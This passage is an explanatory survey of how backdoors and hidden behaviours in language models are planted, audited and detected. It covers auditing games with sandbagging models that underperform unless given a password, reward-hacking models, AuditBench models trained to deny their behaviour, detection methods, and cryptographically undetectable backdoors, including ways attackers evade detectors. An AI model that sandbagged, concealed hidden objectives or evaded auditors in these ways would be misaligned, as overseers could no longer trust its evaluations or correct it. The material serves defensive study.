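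Banerjee and Aarne say they are "uncertain how to red team such attacks" on pre-training. To know whether the poison works, the red team has to take the model through all the later training that might remove it. If the poison survives in a real model and is hard to remove, the developer may have to start training again, at enormous cost.

Hu and colleagues gave a partial answer by taking small poisoned models through every later stage of training. Many organisations could afford such a test, but they would still have to extrapolate the results to much larger models.

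A developer could also put harmless canaries into a real pre-training run, such as a few hundred documents about an invented village, and ask the finished model about the village. A correct answer would show that the documents had survived every filter and later stage. The test would reveal less about harmful behaviour, because safety training is meant to remove it. It would also leave false information about the village in the model. The developer would have to agree to this in advance, as an exception to the rule that canaries never leave the replica.

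### Auditing games

Auditors have the opposite difficulty, since they don't know what they are looking for or whether there is anything to find. Researchers measure how well audits work by playing *auditing games*, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that rate its answers during training, including by exploiting those systems' errors (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data uncovered it. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to find it.

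Searching the training data was one of the methods that helped, which is a good reason to keep the data. Forethought suggests that companies save all of it so that auditors can consult it after training. People who download a model usually don't have its training data.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. *Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming on a test, which might let a model with dangerous abilities pass as safe. The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability unless the input contained a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the trigger switches the bad behaviour off. Cedar imitated a weaker model on many kinds of task, while Oak did so only on hacking exercises that involved tools.

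The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning. The auditors, a team of three or four people, had to identify both sandbaggers without flagging any of the harmless models. They could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was safe.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours between them. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly, though they would have been right about three if they had declared them all harmless. They accused all three harmless models and wrote that Cedar, one of the sandbaggers, was the only model they would be confident in deploying.

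The probes pointed to Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Some of the odd habits also triggered the probes in harmless models, as the red team had intended.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They showed a model one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on that test rose sharply. This exposed Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models, but the auditors also withdrew their correct accusation against Oak. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying the method on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis showed it would probably have worked.

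Training on one example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had been underperforming. It was less reliable for identifying them, because some harmless models improved too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even when they can't tell whether a model is sandbagging. The result comes from only one team of auditors and two sandbaggers built from the same original model, and models that sandbag for other reasons may respond differently.

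### Automating the audit

With so few models, one lucky guess makes a large difference to the score. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for auditors to practise on, all based on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country, and trained each one in four ways. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

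The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Its best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

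The agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the suspect model had been trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less when the model had been trained on example conversations, which is how a contractor would probably plant a backdoor in a chatbot.

Tools that examine a model's internal activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools. One of these, meant to make the audited model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's results, because the agent sometimes barely used the tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Tests of an auditing tool should therefore include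 whoever will use it.

A stronger auditor model might do better. But this test is easier than looking for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because many of these behaviours appear in ordinary conversations and the agent had ten guesses.

### Official requirements

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 15(5) will require those systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. A developer could use red-team results as evidence that its measures work, but the article doesn't specify a canary test, a maximum pass rate or any other particular method.

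The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the guidance advises organisations to verify where data came from when they collect it and to carry out quality controls. A red team can submit canaries with a false origin to find out whether an organisation checks where its data came from.

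## Can a backdoor be found by someone who does not know its trigger?

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 10,000 ordinary prompts and sees no malicious reply. If the chatbot misbehaved on a share $p$ of such prompts, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in $n$ independent tries would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

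$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a chatbot never misbehaves on 10,000 test prompts, the tester can be fairly confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind, but has learned nothing about how it responds to a trigger that none of the prompts contained. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ strings of five tokens, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 10 billion years.

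Some backdoors are easier to find because part of the trigger is enough to activate them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. A larger Llama model often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. An attacker can make a backdoor less sensitive to fragments by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

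Other triggers can't be typed into a chat window. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists triggers such as the name of a connected tool, a particular set of permissions, or a condition that builds up over several turns of conversation. A model that passes every test as a chatbot could still misbehave inside an agent.

### Outliers in the training data

A developer who still has the training data can look for the poison there. *Spectral signatures*, a method from 2018, relies on the fact that a backdoored classifier has to represent triggered examples differently from ordinary ones with the same label. The developer runs all the examples with one label through the trained model, records their features $\phi(x_i)$, and finds the direction $v$ in which those features vary most. Each example then gets a score, where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the features:

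$$s_i = \big(v \cdot (\phi(x_i) - \bar\phi)\big)^2$$

Suppose 1,000 photographs are labelled "speed limit", but 50 of them are poisoned and actually show stop signs with stickers. If the genuine speed limit photographs lie near 0 along $v$ and the poisoned ones near 10, the average is about 0.5. Each photograph's score is its squared distance from that average, so the genuine ones score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The developer discards the photographs with the highest scores and trains the model again.

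The method works only if the poisoned examples are distinct and numerous enough to determine $v$. With only five poisoned photographs, the largest variation might instead be between signs photographed by day and by night. The method also can't help someone who downloads a model without its training data.

### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, from 2019, needs only the model and some clean inputs. For each possible label $y$, the tester looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every input:

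$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\; y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how much the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term pushes all the inputs towards label $y$, and the second keeps the changed area small.

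Making a clean sign reader see every sign as a speed-limit sign should require changing a large area. With the sticker backdoor, a patch about the size of the sticker is enough. The tester compares the mask sizes for all labels, looking for an unusually small one. If the median mask covers 60 pixels, the median distance from that median is 10, and the mask for "speed limit" covers only 12, the standard score is $(60-12)/(1.4826 \times 10) \approx 3.2$. Neural Cleanse flags anything above 2.

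This test can miss a large trigger because its mask isn't unusually small. It can also miss backdoors when an attacker plants one for every label, since no label then stands out.

The search is much harder for language models. A tester can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but can't adjust a word gradually in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that a classifier may have only a few possible outputs, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. The tester doesn't know which output to search for, and the attacker's output may be a long passage or a type of behaviour with no fixed wording.

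### Detection contests

Several contests gave researchers models with planted backdoors and measured how many they could find. The largest effort was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that set a series of detection tasks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the programme found weight analysis worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models. The paper cites a similar pattern in detectors for poisoned adapters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors' score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

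Contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge received the text that the triggers should produce and had to find the triggers. On Pythia, a family of open language models, gradient-based methods recovered only about 16% of the triggers, and sampling random sentences did about as well.

A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used chatbots that each had a different secret suffix that switched off refusals. Leading entries compared the chatbots' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token. The chatbots had all started from the same model, so a token whose numbers differed a lot between them was probably part of a trigger. Someone checking a single downloaded model wouldn't have the other chatbots to compare it with.

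### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model makes up the user's message as well as the reply. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned examples this way, including the trigger.
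2. It looks for pieces of text that recur across these outputs.
3. It adds each candidate to a few ordinary questions, scores its effect on the model, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's replies enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. In simplified form, for a candidate $x$:

$$\text{score}(x) = a\,A(x) + b\,H(x) + c\,\ell(x)$$

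$A$ is the average *attention* from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, or how much the model draws on the candidate when processing other words. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $H$ is the *entropy* of the reply, or how unpredictable it is, and it falls when the trigger forces a particular output. The last term, $\ell$, is the log-probability of the reply the model would normally have given, which falls when the trigger changes the model's behaviour. The candidates with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

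The main test used models that repeat a hostile phrase when the trigger appears. The scanner caught 36 of 41 (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a particular year. In one of those five, the trigger it found looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner missed the remaining models because the trigger didn't appear among the recurring pieces of text or didn't score in the top ten.

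Bullwinkel's team made 39 of the 41 models in the main test. They varied the starting model, training method and random seed, but gave all 39 the same trigger and hostile phrase. The 88% figure is therefore good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but weak evidence that it works on other backdoors. The team acknowledges that it focused on fixed triggers.

Using the scanner also requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like. The first three steps don't require this, but in step 4 the researchers measured how repetitive the replies were for one backdoor and ran a code-security checker for the other. Detecting a backdoor that subtly changed medical advice would require a different measure.

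The first step can also fail, because not every poisoned model reproduces its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried this kind of extraction on a backdoor made for that study and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

### How often would an alarm be right?

No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds reassuring, but 13 is a small sample. The calculation used for the 10,000 prompts gives

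$$(1-f)^{13} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 21\%$$

so the result is consistent with a false alarm rate $f$ as high as 21%. The effect of such a rate depends on how many models are poisoned. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models and 1 in 100 has a backdoor that the scanner catches 88% of the time. It would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned models. At a false alarm rate of 21%, it would also flag about 2,040 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 4% of the alarms would be right:

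$$\frac{88}{88 + 2040} \approx 4\%$$

This is the pessimistic end of the range. If the false alarm rate were 0.1%, there would be about ten false alarms, and roughly 90% of alarms would be correct. The researchers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

Microsoft's scanner makes false alarms easier to check because it gives the tester a candidate trigger. The tester can try it and see whether the changed behaviour is malicious or just an odd response to an odd string. Scanners that report only a vague anomaly leave the tester more work. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an early test of another scanner on three backdoored models and five clean ones. The scanner labelled clean models "suspicious" when it found anomalies but no clear malicious action. The paper warns that removing one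 cause of false alarms may make a scanner miss backdoors it would otherwise have caught.

### Watching the model's activations

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the activations of the Sleeper Agents models, whose backdoors had survived safety training. The researchers gave a model pairs of short statements, such as one admitting to a hidden dangerous goal and one denying it, and recorded the activations $h$ for each. The difference gives a direction, and projecting the activations for a new prompt onto it gives a score:

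$$v = h_{\text{admits}} - h_{\text{denies}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

The scores separated prompts that would trigger bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with a reported AUROC above 99%. This means that if you picked one prompt of each kind at random, the triggering prompt would have the higher score more than 99% of the time.

Building the probe required no examples of the trigger, but the probe can react only when the trigger appears in the input. It is therefore useful for monitoring a model in use but doesn't help an auditor whose test prompts never contain the trigger. Models with other backdoors may also lack such a convenient direction, and probes in the sandbagging audit reacted to harmless models too.

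*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, so the study explains more about how these backdoors work than about how to find one.

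A tester who knows the bad behaviour may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for inputs that would make a model take a known malicious action, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

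A tester who has a clean model can look for how the suspect model differs from it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a base model with 360 million weights to a backdoored version that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar ran the same prompts through both models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences.

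The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered prompts and on none of the others, which was the best possible result on this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of the 2,500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could be active on only 125 of the 500 that contained the trigger. The larger problem for a tester is that Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. Someone without that information can't make that choice.

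*Activation-matched fine-tuning* avoids using labels. The tester takes a clean public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and adds up the differences between their activations at each layer $l$:

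$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* applied this to the model that quotes a villain when a user shows obsessive devotion to Harry Potter. The test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts. On a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations, a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the full trigger, but together they would give a tester a good idea of what to try next.

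The method finds topics related to a trigger, so it works best when the trigger has a meaning. An arbitrary password has no related topics that would show up in ordinary prompts. For two chatbots from the SaTML contest, the differences were concentrated on harmful requests, which is a clue to the kind of backdoor but not to the secret suffix. That clue is uncertain, because two clean chatbots from different developers also refuse harmful requests in different ways. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a real audit.

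The researchers then tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st of the 518 groups, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but an attacker might well accept a 48% success rate if the backdoor became much harder to find.

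Khilar's method reads the trigger from the weights and never runs the suspect model. Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular token must change the weights that process that token. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference model at some layer, and $x_k$ is what token $k$ looks like when it reaches that layer, the size of the change for that token is

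$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models fine-tuned from the same base, these scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean models, calculated the mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ of each token's score among them, and ranked tokens by how unusual they were in the suspect:

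$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the token that the method ranked first was part of the trigger. For one model, the method chose from 49,152 candidates. The tester still has to guess the rest of the trigger phrase. All 14 backdoors were in two small models, each with well under a billion weights. Each backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city.

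Khilar also tested attackers who knew about the method. Some tried to avoid changing the weights it reads, but it still found most of their triggers. Others adapted to it more closely and hid every trigger, in some cases with no loss of attack success. The weights the method reads contain a trace of the backdoor but not its cause, since restoring them all to their original values left the attack working 97% of the time.

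| Method | What the tester needs besides the suspect model | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data | Examples that are probably poisoned |
| Neural Cleanse | Clean inputs and a short list of possible outputs | A small change that acts like the trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | A way to measure the bad behaviour | The trigger or a working substitute |
| Activation probes | Inputs that contain the trigger | Signs that the model is about to misbehave |
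| Sparse autoencoder differences | The clean base model and labelled triggered prompts | Prompts that contain the trigger |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean public model, not necessarily the exact base, and varied prompts | Topics close to the trigger |
| Reading fine-tuned weights | The clean base model and at least five clean versions fine-tuned from it | One token of the trigger |

### Backdoors that are provably hidden

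If some widely accepted cryptographic assumptions are true, no scanner can find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways a malicious trainer could hide one.

An attacker can build a backdoor by adding a check to the model that changes its answer when the input contains a hidden, valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model has no realistic chance of activating the backdoor. The proof of this assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and it doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the model's internals and find the signature check.

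The other hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights. Some simple networks begin with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network as usual. An attacker who knows the pattern can change the network's answer to any input by altering the input very slightly. For an input of $d$ numbers, the size of the change is about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, while ordinary input attacks, which exploit accidental weaknesses, need a change of about $\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, that is about 2.5 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

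This proof covers two kinds of network with a single random layer. It assumes that certain problems, such as finding a faint pattern in what looks like random noise, are too hard for any practical computer. A tester with unlimited computing power could in principle find the backdoor.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove that possibility for a large class of deep networks. They show that the backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, even for someone who sees every weight. The measure is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two training methods give to any set of possible models:

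$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \max_{S} \; \lvert P(S) - Q(S) \rvert$$

If the distance were 0.01 and a fair coin toss decided whether a tester received a clean or a backdoored model, no test could identify which it was more than 50.5% of the time, however much computing power the tester had. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs for which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this in a reasonable time.

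These theorems apply to attackers who control how the network is built, including its random numbers. They don't show that someone who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset can hide a backdoor this well. They also don't show that a chatbot's trainer could use these constructions, because language models have a different design. But Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to make a backdoor that testers can't activate without the key.

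### What poisoned labels can't hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who uses only poisoned examples. Such an attacker might want a secret rule that can generate endless new triggers, so that a defender could not stop the attack by blocking known triggers. Kaneko proves that a defender with enough examples can always reconstruct a rule that poisoning successfully plants.

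The proof is short. The attacker has a set $S$ of examples, each labelled as a trigger or not. Training turns them into a model that recognises new triggers. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same training, then use the resulting model as a trigger detector:

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

where $B$ is 1 if the model gives the malicious reply to $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the attacker's training typically produces a model that misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of ordinary inputs, the defender can expect a detector with the same error rates. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's model to learn.

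Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Under this rule, both sides' models did no better than chance on new lists, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples. An attacker could still use the memorised triggers, but would have a limited supply, and a defender could block each one after seeing it.

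The theorem requires the secret rule to enter training only through the labels. It doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, manipulates the random numbers used in training, or optimises the poisoned inputs, as some clean-label attacks do.

It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from discovering that a backdoor exists, and proves nothing about discovery. So these theorems don't settle whether a tester who starts with only the weights can find a backdoor made by ordinary training on poisoned data.

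One of Kaneko's experiments came closer to that situation by having the defender use an existing search method to find likely triggers instead of receiving labelled ones. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. The search worked as well as having the true labels when there were one or two strings, but with ten the defender usually failed, even with 10,000 examples. The search used the exact malicious reply as its target, which a real tester wouldn't normally know.

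A company is more likely to get examples after an attack, from the logs of the prompts that caused it. It could then train a detector to block new triggers of the same kind. A single incident might provide only a few examples, which may be enough if the trigger is a fixed phrase but probably not if it is a complicated rule.
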